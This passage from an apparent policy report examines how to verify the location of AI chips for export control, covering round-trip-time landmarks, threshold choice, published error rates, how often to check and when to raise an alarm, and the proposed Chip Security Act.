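A monthly window also leaves an honest site few chances to retry. If the landmark is down on the first Monday, the site cannot pass that month, so the schedule needs a spare date.

Advance notice of downtime avoids the security problem because it requires no connection to the cluster. For example, the operator could email the verifier to say that it will take the site offline from 20:00 on Friday to 20:00 on Sunday to replace the cooling system. The notice doesn't prove where the chips are, but it commits the operator to a time when they must respond to checks again.

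That commitment is a useful safeguard for a weekend closure, because a smuggler who flew the chips to Shanghai on Friday night would have to bring them back before getting much use out of them. A six-month closure would give the smuggler six months to use them, so the verifier should also ask for an inspection. The operator can't announce a power cut in advance but can report it afterwards, and the electricity company can confirm it.

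### A landmark inside the air gap

The verifier could also put a landmark inside the facility, on the cluster's network, so that chips would answer it over a few hundred metres of cable. If a reply takes 0.2 ms, the chip is within 20 km of the landmark. The landmark would sign its results, and staff would carry them out on a disk or send them through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

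A local landmark preserves the air gap, but timing only shows that a chip is within a certain distance of the landmark, so the check depends on knowing where the landmark is. According to Scott Best of the chip company Rambus, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, the owner of a private data centre can impersonate outside servers and make a chip calculate that it is 5 ms from one of them. Signed messages prevent the impersonation, but an owner could still move the real landmark to Shanghai with the cluster, and every chip would continue to pass.

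The same weakness affects a system that Mark Tehranipoor, of the University of Florida and Caspia Technologies, describes in the article. Its machines ping their neighbours, which reveals whether one has left the group. He says this confirms that the machines are together but not where they are.

Timing the inner landmark from outside would solve the problem, but it requires messages in both directions. A machine with two-way links to both the internet and the cluster would end the air gap, and a data diode carries data only one way, so it can't return a reply. The verifier therefore has to send inspectors, who could fix the landmark to the building, seal it and return unannounced to check the seal.

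This is still less work than examining 1,000 chips. At Brass and Aarne's prices, the extra server would cost less than $10,000 in its first year, excluding the inspectors' travel. For a large air-gapped cluster, an internal landmark with occasional surprise visits is probably best, because the visits confirm the landmark's location and the landmark checks the chips' locations between visits.

### Permits that expire

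Operating licences of the kind Petrie and colleagues discuss can also work without a connection. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists "offline licensing" among possible ways to enforce location rules. In one version, the chip produces a request containing its identity and an unpredictable number. Staff carry the request out on a disk, the authority signs a permit for the next 90 days, and staff carry the permit back in. The chip checks the signature and keeps working, but it stops if nobody repeats the process before the permit expires.

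The permit is evidence of the chip's location only if the authority requires an inspection before each renewal. Otherwise, an accomplice at the declared site could receive the file and email it to Shanghai. The permit does limit how long a smuggler can benefit from not responding to location checks. If the authority refuses to renew it, a smuggled chip becomes unusable within 90 days, even if it never connects to anything.

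A failure under this method does more harm to an honest operator than a failure under the other methods. If an inspector is ill or a renewal form goes missing, the whole cluster can stop on the same day. The chips also need hardware that enforces the expiry date and that the owner can't bypass, so the method may not work for chips already in use.

According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), the US congressman Bill Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. An air-gapped cluster can comply if a signed file is enough, but not if the chip has to contact a live server.

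### How fisheries rules treat a silent transmitter

Fisheries authorities face a similar problem when a fishing vessel stops reporting its position. The captain may have a broken transmitter or may be fishing in forbidden waters. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 404/2011 dealt with this in detail. (The EU has since revised its fisheries control law, so the figures here describe the rules as written in 2011.)

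Larger vessels normally had to report by satellite at least once every two hours. If the satellite device failed, the captain had to send the vessel's position every four hours by other means. If the monitoring centre received nothing for 12 hours, it had to notify the captain or the operator. If this happened more than three times in a year, the country where the vessel was registered had to have the device thoroughly checked.

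A vessel with a broken device could not leave port again until the authorities were satisfied that the device worked, unless they let the vessel sail for repairs to the device. A captain in port could switch the device off after giving notice, as long as the next report showed that the vessel had not moved.

Much of this would suit chips. Rules could require an operator whose connection fails to report the fault by phone or email, and require the verifier to ask about an unexplained silence before treating it as suspicious. Repeated failures could lead to an inspection of the equipment. The rule for vessels in port is a good model for planned maintenance.

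The intervals and the penalty would not transfer so easily. A fishing vessel has to return to port to sell its catch, where the authorities can stop it. A data centre can run for years without needing anything from BIS, so the nearest equivalent is to hold up its next order of chips. That matters to an operator who is expanding, but not to a smuggler who has already sold the last shipment and never intended to buy another under the same name.

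## Where to set the tolerance threshold

If the tolerance threshold is low, honest chips fail the check whenever network queues or detours slightly delay their replies. Raising it reduces these false alarms but gives chips in prohibited locations more time to reply and pass. The verifier can avoid both errors only if even a delayed honest chip replies faster than any chip across the border could, which usually requires a landmark close to the honest chip.

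The verifier can derive the threshold from the speed of light, from delays between landmarks or from the chip's own past results. The choice matters because the threshold could be anything from 6.4 to 16 ms for the Tokyo chip and the Osaka landmark, with China as the only forbidden territory.

### The speed of light as a limit

The usual rule takes the speed of light in fibre, 200 km per millisecond one way. Brass and Aarne also consider the speed in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed by any route. Counting both directions, each millisecond of RTT then stands for 150 km instead of 100, so the threshold becomes:

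vacuum threshold (ms) = distance from landmark to nearest forbidden territory (km) / 150

This cuts the permitted RTT by a third. Osaka is 957 km from the nearest point in China, so its threshold falls from 9.6 to 6.4 ms. If the Tokyo chip usually responds in 7.0 ms, it now fails every check, even when network traffic is light.

The stricter rule is harder for honest chips to pass because their traffic still travels through fibre, and rarely in a straight line. *CPV* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2015) cites an estimate that data crosses the internet at about four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 133 km per millisecond one way, or 67 km per millisecond of RTT. At that speed, a chip 400 km from its landmark would have an RTT of 6 ms. The fibre rule would place it within 600 km of the landmark, and the vacuum rule within 900 km.

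Brass and Aarne guess that the vacuum rule might fail honest chips in more than 50% of cases, but they give little evidence for this. They mention "a moderate amount of experimentation with real landmark ping times" but don't say how many measurements they made or where the landmarks were.

The failure rate also depends heavily on geography. A chip in Chicago would answer a landmark in Dallas in about 19 ms over an ordinary path. Dallas is roughly 9,600 km from China, so even the vacuum threshold is 64 ms, which leaves the chip 45 ms of slack. This chip would almost never fail the rule that the Tokyo chip fails every day, so a single failure rate for all chips means little without the landmarks' locations.

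Even so, the remark is plausible for sites that need a tight bound. Assuming signals travel at fibre speed, Sheng and colleagues could confirm only about two-thirds of their honest devices to within 1,000 km. They would have confirmed fewer under the vacuum rule, which makes every circle 1.5 times as wide.

The vacuum rule is worth this drawback only if a smuggler could send signals faster than light travels in fibre. Brass and Aarne mention satellite links, but think switching the signal between fibre and radio or laser might take too long. They would keep the fibre speed unless the threat proves more serious.

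Rough geometry suggests setting the threshold separately for each landmark. Suppose a satellite 550 km up passes exactly halfway between a smuggled chip and the landmark. From Shanghai to Osaka, the round trip takes at least 12 ms, so the chip fails even the fibre threshold of 9.6 ms. From Hainan to Singapore, it takes at least 15.5 ms, so the chip could pass the fibre threshold of 19.7 ms. The vacuum threshold of 13.1 ms would catch it, and the Singapore landmark can use that threshold without a false alarm because the honest chip in Johor answers in 1 ms. At Osaka the vacuum threshold would cause false alarms, and in this example it is hardly needed.

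### Curves calibrated on real traffic

A calibrated curve usually gives a smaller circle than a speed-of-light limit for the same RTT, because the curve uses delays from real paths while the limit assumes every path is perfectly straight.

In Sheng and colleagues' method, each landmark pings servers at known locations and plots their distance against RTT. It then connects the points with the greatest distance for their RTT, skipping any that would make the curve fall. When the landmark later times a chip, it uses this curve to estimate the chip's greatest likely distance.

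They began with servers up to 2,000 km from the landmark. Leaving out more distant servers with unusually fast connections would have made the curve too optimistic, so they added every server that responded as quickly as those in the first group, including some that were 3,500 km away.

The IAPS outline proposes a similar curve for AI chips, with about 95% of the observations below it. It credits the method to Sheng and colleagues, but their basic curve runs through the outermost points, so essentially none lie above it. They also describe a version that discards the points with the most distance per millisecond, for use when landmarks don't trust each other. Because this can remove honest measurements, they suggest enlarging the resulting distances, by a factor of 1.2 in their example.

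With a 95% curve, one observation in 20 came from a server that was farther away than the curve allows. A chip with an equally fast path would get a circle that is too small to contain it. The consequence depends on what the verifier is checking:

- If the chip has to be at its registered address, an honest chip fails because the circle excludes its true position.
- If the chip only has to be outside forbidden territory, the small circle does an honest chip no harm. But a chip in China with an unusually fast path might appear to be outside China and pass.

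In a check against smuggling, the 5% therefore suggests a risk of missed diversions, not a rate of false alarms. The physical limit doesn't have this problem as long as no signal travels faster than the assumed speed.

The error grows when the verifier requires a chip to be inside several circles at once. If each of five landmarks has a 5% chance of drawing its circle too small, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one circle excludes the chip is:

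1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Allowing one of the five circles to disagree reduces this to about 2%. Sheng and colleagues use a similar rule to protect against corrupted landmarks, and it also helps with accidental errors.

Calibration greatly improves precision. Sheng and colleagues compared their curve with an older method that fits a straight line to each landmark's measurements. Their curve confirmed 95% of the honest devices to within 1,000 km, compared with about 85% for the straight line and 67% for the fibre speed.

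In the Tokyo example, suppose calibration gives Osaka a rate of 60 km per millisecond of RTT. The threshold for the nearest point in China then rises from 9.6 to about 16 ms, and the chip's slack rises from 2.6 to about 9 ms. The chip would now pass even with a detour of 300 km each way, which would make it fail under the fibre rule.

The drawback of a curve that allows for detours is that a smuggler with a fast private line might pass. Light can travel from Shanghai to Osaka and back through straight fibre in 13.6 ms, while the ordinary internet takes about 48 ms, so a smuggler with an ordinary connection still fails. Brass and Aarne estimate that dark fibre, which is spare cable that a customer leases for private use, rents for $100–1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800–117,000 a month for the short distance from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. Dark fibre doesn't help against the 100 km rule, because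 the rule is already based on the speed of light in fibre.

A single wrong record can also distort a curve that runs through the outermost points. If the misregistered device that Alpay and Alpay discarded had been used in a calibration, the curve would have risen to the false distance and stayed there for every longer delay. The verifier should first discard any point that breaks the physical limit, although this won't catch smaller errors.

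A cruder correction subtracts a fixed delay. *Server Location Verification (SLV) and Server Location Pinning* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2017) subtracts about 5 ms from each measurement between a landmark and a web server to allow for slow connections at the edge of the network. The allowance makes sense there because the method compares delays with each other and doesn't convert them to kilometres. In a check that uses the 100 km rule, it would move the boundary by 500 km. The Osaka threshold would become 14.6 ms, which a chip in Shanghai could meet over a direct line.

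### A baseline for each site

The verifier can also compare a chip's RTT with its past values. Suppose the Tokyo chip's minimum RTT has stayed between 6.9 and 7.4 ms for a month. A reply in 8 ms would then be unusual, although it would still prove that the chip is within 800 km of Osaka and therefore outside China.

*5G CATS* (2026) applies this approach to chips that answer through a 5G mobile network. It sets the threshold for each mobile cell at the 99.9th percentile of honest round-trip times, so an honest chip should miss about one round in a thousand. It then adds the known delay of the equipment between the cell and the verifier. A chip that misses a round loses at most one lease period, the time for which it has permission to run.

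In simulation, honest chips' round-trip times varied by only 2.6 ms, and a relay from 300 km away exceeded the threshold in every round. In a replay test, no honest chip stopped for more than one round. These results are encouraging, but they depend on a mobile network that schedules messages tightly. Delays on the public internet vary far more and come from equipment that the verifier doesn't control.

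Estimating such a high percentile also takes a lot of data. To see ten honest replies above the 99.9th percentile, the verifier would need about 10,000 checks. That takes a week at one check a minute, 14 months at one an hour and 27 years at one a day. A verifier who checks daily would have to accept a less precise limit or combine data from many chips at the same site.

A baseline of a chip's past response times is most useful when the chip is where it should be but responds too slowly to pass the physical check. For example, a chip whose domestic traffic goes through a foreign city might always respond in 16 ms when the threshold is 10 ms. It fails every physical check, but a steady 16 ms for a year is some evidence that nobody has moved it. This evidence is useful only if an inspector or another reliable method confirmed the chip's location when the record began. If the chip was already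 in Shanghai by then, the steady times suggest only that it stayed there.

Slow baselines are also easy to imitate. If somebody moves this chip across a border to a place where it can answer in 12 ms, a program can wait another 4 ms before each reply, so the record stays at 16 ms. A fast baseline is harder to imitate because nobody can remove delay that comes from distance.

The verifier also has to decide when to update the baseline. If it never does, a permanent routing change would make a chip that hasn't moved fail every check. But if the baseline updates automatically, a smuggler can add half a millisecond of delay each week until the baseline is high enough to hide a move. It would be safer to update only when other evidence explains the change, such as a similar shift at neighbouring machines.

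For most sites, a departure from the baseline should prompt another measurement, not count as a failed check. If the Johor chip's RTT to Singapore jumps from 1 to 4 ms, something has changed, but a 4 ms RTT still means the chip is within 400 km of Singapore. That rules out Hainan, which is 1,970 km away.

### Error rates from published tests

The table shows how often three methods wrongly rejected machines that were in the right place and accepted false locations.

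| Test | Honest machines | Honest machines rejected | False locations tested | False locations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues, all machines | 146 | 12–13% | 2,301 | 7–9% |
| Abdou and colleagues, honest machines away from the edges | about 49 | 2% | 2,301 | about 1% |
| Sheng and colleagues, 1,000 km limit, 22 landmarks | 450 | 20% | 206 | None |
| Same limit, 37 landmarks | 450 | 15% | 206 | None |
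| Same limit, 450 landmarks | 450 | 5% | 206 | None |
| 1,500 km limit, 450 landmarks | 450 | 2% | 206 | 10% |
| Alpay and Alpay, B200 | 1 | None | 11 | None |
| Alpay and Alpay, V100 | 1 | None | 11 | None |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the methods tested different things. Abdou and colleagues tested whether a machine was inside a triangle formed by three landmarks. The three smaller triangles that the machine forms with each pair of landmarks have the same total area as the large one if the machine is inside it, and a greater total area if it is outside. The method uses delays as the side lengths and allows a small mismatch in area. It doesn't convert delays to kilometres at a fixed rate, so congestion that slows all the paths together should affect the result less.

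The test, run in April 2013, used 80 PlanetLab machines in the United States and Canada and 34 triangles with areas between 32,000 and 500,000 square kilometres. Each machine's claimed location was the centre of a triangle. The method rejected false claims much more reliably when the claimed location was far from the true one, and it rejected 97% of those more than 200 km away.

The 2% figure leaves out honest machines close to the edge of a triangle, which are the hardest to judge. It also rests on very few cases. Abdou and colleagues tested the full method and two simplified versions, each with 10, 100 and 600 rounds of measurement. The rejection rate for the honest machines they counted was always 2.0%, 4.1%, 10% or 24%, which match 1, 2, 5 and 12 machines out of 49. If there were 49 machines, the 2% figure represents a single rejection and would still be compatible with a true rate of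 nearly 10%.

Abdou and colleagues also chose the two main settings for each triangle after seeing which machines were honest. With 34 triangles and 146 honest machines, they had about four honest machines per triangle, and only one or two after removing machines near the edges. Settings chosen from so few machines would probably do worse on new ones. The test shows the method can work, but a regulator shouldn't expect 2% in practice.

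Three of the PlanetLab machines had exceptionally high delays for unknown reasons, and the method could not easily distinguish them from machines making false claims. A data centre with a poor connection could have the same problem however carefully the verifier chose the threshold.

One idea from Abdou and colleagues could reduce failures by honest machines without loosening the threshold. Delays often differ by direction. In 55% of 80 landmark pairs, the faster direction took less than three-quarters as long as the slower one. Their method therefore estimates the delay in the faster direction by having the machine forward signed timestamps from one landmark to another. But a machine that selectively delays these messages can make one estimate smaller than the true delay. In their example, delaying one exchange reduces another estimate from 3 to 1. They argue that the triangle test still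 catches the deception, but a check that draws a circle from a single landmark can't safely use such an estimate.

Sheng and colleagues' results show the trade-off more clearly. They tested how far a machine could be from its claimed location in the United States, with false claims from 206 machines in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba. With 450 landmarks and a limit of 1,000 km, the method caught all 206 but rejected 5% of the honest machines, or about 22. Raising the limit to 1,500 km cut the share of honest machines rejected to 2%, or nine, but let through about 21 false claims.

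If 100 of 10,000 chips were in forbidden places and the same rates applied, the stricter limit would fail 495 compliant chips and catch all 100 smuggled ones. The looser limit would fail 198 compliant chips and miss 10 smuggled ones, avoiding about 30 false alarms for each smuggled chip it missed. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to a chip after it fails.

The 1,000 km limit was chosen after the results showed that every false claim was above it, so a perfect detection rate on the same 206 machines was guaranteed. New data could easily include a few false claims below the limit, which would go undetected. The method would also be too imprecise near a border. Even with 450 landmarks, it could place only about 45% of honest machines within 100 km, so more than half would fail a 100 km limit.

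Increasing the number of landmarks from 22 to 450 cut the failure rate for machines reporting their true location from 20% to 5% and hardly changed the results for false claims. Relaxing the limit also reduced these failures, but it had a much larger effect on the results for false claims.

VerLoc, a location method for decentralised networks, is less useful for setting the threshold. According to the IAPS outline, Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error below 100 km in 2022, using 80 landmarks in Europe from a network of 3,500 machines. Failed checks come from the largest errors, and a median doesn't show how large those are. A method with a median error of 80 km could still misplace one machine in 20 by 1,000 km.

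Alpay and Alpay's test in June 2026 is the only one in the table that used AI chips. They used RIPE Atlas devices as landmarks and located a rented B200 to within 44 km of its claimed data centre and a rented V100, a much older model, to within 270 km. They ruled out all 11 decoy sites in both cases. This is good evidence that ordinary measuring devices can locate a working AI server, but the decoys were spread around the world, which makes them easier to reject than a site just across a border.

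Each chip's location result also came from one round of measurements during a short rental. Alpay and Alpay ran another chip, an RTX 5090, at full load for six hours, but they were testing whether they could recognise it by its internal timing, not whether they could locate it. Two successful measurements are not enough to calculate a monthly failure rate. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips, and several months of results from it would be more useful.

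In the larger tests, a 5% failure rate across machines probably means that a few machines with poor connections fail nearly every check while most pass nearly every time, not that each machine fails 5% of its checks. Repeating the check would help with occasional failures but would do little for a site that is always slow.

### What a looser threshold gains and costs

A simple model shows how the failure rate of one chip changes with the threshold. Assume that the Tokyo chip's minimum RTT is 7.0 ms in 90% of checks. In the other 10%, congestion or a detour adds some delay, with an average of 4 ms. Small delays are common and large ones rare, following an exponential distribution. The failure rate is then:

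failure rate = 10% × e^(−slack / 4)

| Threshold (ms) | Basis | Honest checks that fail | Chips in China that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | Vacuum speed to the nearest Chinese soil | 100% | None |
| 9.6 | Fibre speed to the nearest Chinese soil | 5.2% | None over fibre |
| 13.6 | Fibre speed to Shanghai | 1.9% | Some in the north-east, over unusually direct paths |
| 16.0 | Calibrated at 60 km per millisecond | 1.1% | Some in the north-east over ordinary paths, or in Shanghai over a fast private line |

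The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern would hold for many similar distributions. Raising the threshold by one millisecond from 9.6 ms lowers the rate of honest failures by about 1.2 percentage points, while the same increase from 16 ms lowers it by only about 0.2. Each added millisecond extends the radius within which a chip could pass by the same 100 km, so further loosening prevents fewer honest failures for the same loss of precision.

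The 13.6 ms threshold may be a sensible compromise. It assumes that a smuggler would take the chips to a large data centre in or beyond Shanghai rather than to the nearest border village in Jilin. Somebody would have to review that assumption regularly, because smugglers can use a published threshold to work out where chips would still pass the check.

The benefit also depends on how long the worst delays are. If the added delay averages 10 ms instead of 4 ms, the failure rate at 9.6 ms is 7.7%, and raising the threshold to 16 ms only reduces it to 4.1%. No useful threshold would help with a cable cut that adds 50 ms for three weeks.

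A landmark in Tokyo would work better than any of these adjustments. If the chip usually responded to it in 1 ms and the added delays stayed the same, the slack under the fibre rule would be 9.8 ms and the failure rate would be about 0.9%. That is slightly lower than with the calibrated threshold in Osaka, and no chip in China could pass the check over fibre.

If no closer landmark is available, the verifier could use two thresholds. A chip would pass only if its reply arrived within the physical limit, and the verifier would use the calibrated curve to decide which failures to investigate first. If the Tokyo chip answers Osaka in 10.0 ms, it fails, but its calibrated distance of 600 km suggests a modest detour. A reply in 48 ms gives a calibrated distance of about 2,900 km and should be investigated sooner.

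## How often to check and when to raise an alarm

When a verifier checks many chips often, even a low failure rate produces a steady flow of failed checks:

expected failed checks = chips × checks per chip × failure rate

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 chips once a day, and a chip that hasn't been moved fails 0.1% of its checks. Even if nobody has moved a chip, the verifier will get 100 failed checks a day, or 36,500 a year.

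The 0.1% rate is an assumption, and the true rate depends on each site's threshold and landmarks. If all 100,000 chips had the 5.2% failure rate of the modelled Tokyo chip, 5,200 checks would fail each day. Chips in Chicago would almost never give a slow result, so nearly all their failures would be silent.

If an honest chip has a 0.1% chance of failing each check, it has a 31% chance of failing at least one daily check in a year. With hourly checks, it is almost certain to fail at least once. A verifier who treated every failed check as an alarm would eventually suspect nearly every owner.

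### Several failures in a row

The obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after several consecutive failures. If failures were independent, the chance of three in a row would be:

0.001³ = 0.000000001

If each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing falsely, and failures are independent, the chance of three false failures in a row is one in a billion. Checking 100,000 chips daily means 36.5 million checks a year, each of which could start such a run. A verifier that raises an alarm after three consecutive failures would therefore expect one false alarm every 27 years. Raising an alarm after two would give about 36 false alarms a year.

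These figures are far too optimistic, because the cause of a failed check will often still be present the next day. A chip behind a broken cable fails its check every day until the cable is repaired. A broken chip never answers again, so waiting will not resolve the roughly 450 chip failures that would occur each year in a fleet of 100,000.

Failures can also cluster at certain times of day. If a link is full every evening from seven to eleven and the verifier always checks at eight, the chip fails every day. Checking at a random hour each day helps, but one check in six still falls in the busy period. Three in a row would do so about once in 216 tries, so the chip would cause one or two false alarms a year. It is better to retry eight and sixteen hours after a failure, because neither retry can then fall in the same four-hour period.

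A count of failed checks also means little unless the interval between checks is known. Three failures in a row span a few hours if checks are hourly, but more than half a year if they are quarterly. The 14.5-hour AWS outage of October 2025 could have caused 14 consecutive failures in an hourly scheme and at most one in a daily scheme. Rules should therefore specify how long a chip may go without passing a check, as well as how many checks it may fail.

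### Counting sites instead of chips

Chips at one site usually share a building, a power supply and a path to the landmark. Suppose the 100,000 chips are at 200 sites of 500 chips each, and every failure comes from an outage that takes a whole site offline for five days. If the average failure rate stays at 0.1%, each site has one such outage every 5,000 days, or about every 14 years. Across the 200 sites, an outage begins every 25 days on average, or about 15 times a year.

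Each outage produces 2,500 failed checks. Over a year that adds up to the same 36,500 as before, but now the three-in-a-row rule raises an alarm for all 500 chips on the third day of each outage. This gives about 7,300 false alarms a year, 200,000 times as many as in the calculation with independent failures.

| Assumption | Failed checks a year | False alarms a year after three failures |
|---|---|---|
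| Each chip fails independently | 36,500 | 0.04 |
| Whole sites fail for five days, counted by chip | 36,500 | 7,300 |
| Whole sites fail for five days, counted by site | 36,500 | 15 |

Counting sites instead of individual alarms leaves few enough cases for a small office to handle. The 500 alarms from one outage have the same cause, so a person needs to investigate only once.

The verifier should count a site as failed only when at least ten of its 500 chips fail. If one failed chip were enough, independent failures at a rate of 0.1% per chip would make an average of 79 of the 200 sites fail every day. With a threshold of ten, independent failures would make a site fail less than once in 10,000 years across all 200 sites. When ten chips do fail together, the verifier can therefore safely assume a common cause.

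That cause could still be relocation. If somebody moves the whole cluster, all 500 chips stop responding together, as they would in a power cut. Moving only some of them is easier to recognise. If 50 chips stop responding and the other 450 at the site still pass, the site's connection is working and the 50 need a separate explanation. The verifier should therefore keep a record for each chip, even if it raises alarms by site.

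In a footnote to their IAPS report, Brass and Aarne similarly expect regulators to prefer monitoring groups of chips with something in common, such as the buyer or the shipping company. Grouping by site helps the verifier recognize an outage, which affects chips that share a connection. But a dishonest buyer may take a few chips from each of several sites, and the verifier would notice this only by counting that buyer's missing chips across all the sites.

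Whole sites can also fail together. If one cable cut disconnects 20 sites on an island, the verifier has one event to investigate rather than 20.

### What patience costs

Requiring repeated failures gives a smuggler more time. The average delay between the moment a chip stops answering from its permitted site and the alarm is:

average delay = half the interval between checks + time spent on retries + grace period

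(The grace period is the time an operator gets to restore or explain a failed check before it becomes an alarm.)

This table compares four intervals between checks for 100,000 chips with a failure rate of 0.1%, before any grace period. In one column, an alarm requires three scheduled checks in a row to fail. In another, the verifier keeps the same schedule but retries eight and sixteen hours after a failure. The last column uses the 2.9-second fingerprinting program tested by Tee and Happel, which serves here as a demanding example of a check that occupies the chip.

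| Interval | Failed checks a year | Average delay, three scheduled failures | Average delay, two quick retries | Computing time per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 876,000 | 2.5 hours | 17 hours | 7 hours |
| Daily | 36,500 | 2.5 days | 28 hours | 18 minutes |
| Monthly | 1,200 | 76 days | 16 days | 35 seconds |
| Quarterly | 400 | 228 days | 46 days | 12 seconds |

Quick retries speed up alarms most when checks are infrequent. A quarterly scheme that waits for three scheduled checks to fail takes seven and a half months to raise an alarm. If the verifier retries a failed check within a day, the delay falls to about six weeks without adding routine checks.

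The burden on the customer's equipment is small at any of these intervals. Even seven hours a year is 0.08% of a chip's time, and a check that requires only signatures would take far less. The traffic is also light. With 20 messages per check, a site of 500 chips checked every hour would exchange about three messages a second with each landmark.

The burden of frequent checks falls mostly on the customer's staff. If a site closes for a weekend to replace its cooling system, hourly checks record 48 failures per chip and daily checks record two, while a monthly check has about a one in 15 chance of falling on that weekend. All 48 hourly failures have the same cause, but unless the rules group them together, staff may have to explain each one.

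The verifier can get most of the benefit of checking every chip daily with far fewer checks by testing a random sample each day. If each of the 500 chips at a site has a one in 30 chance of being chosen on any day, the verifier checks about 17 chips a day. If somebody moves the whole cluster, every chip in the next sample fails. If the owner has secretly sold 50 chips, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about 82% on the first day and 97% by the end of the second. Across all 200 sites, the failure rate of 0.1% would produce about three failed checks a day, compared with 100 if the verifier checked every chip daily.

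The draw should be random. If every chip had a fixed date each month, an owner could move a chip the day after its check and have four weeks before the next one. Rehman sees the same weakness in "periodic" inspections. Random draws take longer to reveal a single missing chip, 30 days on average compared with 15 under a fixed monthly schedule. That delay seems acceptable, since a smuggler with one chip is not much of a threat.

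### How soon a smuggled cluster must be found

An early alarm is more useful if more chips have yet to be shipped. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. At a steady rate, that would be about 44 chips a day, worth about $1.6 million in total.

Suppose that the chips had first been installed and checked in India, and that an alarm about the earliest ones would have stopped the rest. These are generous assumptions, but they show what the delay costs:

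| Scheme | Average delay | Chips gone before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Daily checks, quick retries | 28 hours | 50 |
| Monthly checks, quick retries | 16 days | 700 |
| Quarterly checks, quick retries | 46 days | 2,000 |
| Monthly checks, three scheduled failures | 76 days | 3,300 |
| Quarterly checks, three scheduled failures | 228 days | All 8,000 |

For smuggling of this kind, an alarm within two or three weeks would still prevent most of the loss. Cutting the delay from 28 hours to one hour would save only about 50 more chips.

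Even hourly checks would not keep a single large shipment out of China, because the chips have probably left the country by the time they miss a check. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS says that some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs that go straight into a data centre rack. That is as many Nvidia GPUs as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek claimed to have, according to AI Frontiers.

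An alarm can still help investigators find the seller if it comes soon enough. Grunewald describes shell companies that legally import GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, send them to China and then disappear. An investigator who arrives after three days may find an office with records and staff, but one who arrives after seven months may find only a company registration. Neither article gives a deadline, and the time a shell company stays open surely varies, but this is a good argument for raising an alarm within days or weeks rather than months.

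The interval between checks makes no difference for chips that never report from the permitted country. For these chips, the verifier has to rely on a deadline for first contact. Transformer says investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, and cites a Financial Times report that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months after a brief stop in South-East Asian ports. If the rules allow 90 days for shipping and installation, a smuggler working at that pace could finish before the first deadline passes. A shorter deadline would raise false alarms about honest buyers whose buildings aren't ready, so the verifier should let a buyer ask for more time and require an inspection of the boxes in return.

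### What the proposals specify

The proposals say little about how often to check. The IAPS outline comes closest to a rule for alarms. It suggests comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. It adds that most denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic to make it unreachable, last only hours, so repeating the check helps against those too. The outline draws on interviews with seven computer security and networking academics, but notes that they did not write it and that it shouldn't be read as their views.

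The outline doesn't specify an interval or define "consistent". Both matter because a chip at its declared location can also produce a consistent pattern. A link that is full every evening produces one for months, and a five-day outage produces one for five days. Comparing readings over hours or days deals well with brief disturbances, but it would not clear a chip behind a broken submarine cable. The outline partly addresses this by recommending that further evidence be gathered before a formal investigation, for example by running traceroute and questioning internet providers.

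Brass and Aarne do not specify an interval either. They consider a chip suspicious if it has stopped reporting, but don't say how long the gap in reports must be.

In their September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS "periodically request" that exporters or users start a check, again without specifying an interval. They also describe the method as giving near-real-time information and suggest using it as a continuous first line of detection, which fits hourly or daily checks. If BIS sent requests once a quarter, the information would be up to three months old, though quarterly checks would still be more frequent than the twice-yearly inventory reports the paper describes for validated data centres.

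The proposed Chip Security Act would leave the Commerce Department to decide how often to check a chip's location. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the Act's text as an addition to the annual defence bill. The text lists checks through a trusted landmark among the permitted methods but sets no interval for them. The department could vary its requirements by region and company according to the risk of diversion, so it could presumably require daily checks in one country and monthly checks in another.

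The text provides for a grace period but doesn't specify its length. It would let the department require a report to BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, "taking into account reasonable time for persons to verify or repair" the mechanism.

An earlier draft, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required licence holders to report "promptly" and allowed no time for repairs. But it applied only when they had credible information that a chip was somewhere else, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. A chip that merely stopped responding would probably not have met that test. Under Huizenga's wording, a missing response counts as a failure to confirm the location, so far more outages that involve no wrongdoing could lead to a report. The length of the grace period therefore matters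 much more than it would have under the earlier draft.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill, with minimal changes according to people familiar with the talks, but Congress had not yet passed it. Eastland also reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can track the location of processors for US government audits, but doesn't say how often the software checks.

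### From failed check to alarm

The following sequence would resolve most failures with innocent causes before anyone becomes suspicious. The times and limits are suggestions. Suppose the verifier selects about 17 chips a day to check from a site of 500 in Tokyo, and one of them fails its location check at 20:00 on a Tuesday.

1. **20:00, immediate retry.** The landmark repeats the 20 measurements over the next ten minutes, using several connections. One reply within the threshold shows that the chip is where it should be, and the matter ends there. Otherwise the verifier schedules further tries for 04:00 and 12:00.
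2. **20:10, other landmarks.** Landmarks on other networks try to reach the chip. The verifier also tests the landmark that recorded the failure. If that landmark has lost contact with everything else, the verifier records that no check took place.
3. **20:20, neighbouring machines.** The verifier checks all 500 chips and, if possible, other machines on the same network. If ten or more chips fail, it opens one case for the whole site. If only the eight chips in one server fail, the server has probably broken down or gone missing. If a single chip fails while the other seven in its server pass, the network and the host machine are probably fine, so the chip itself is either faulty or gone.
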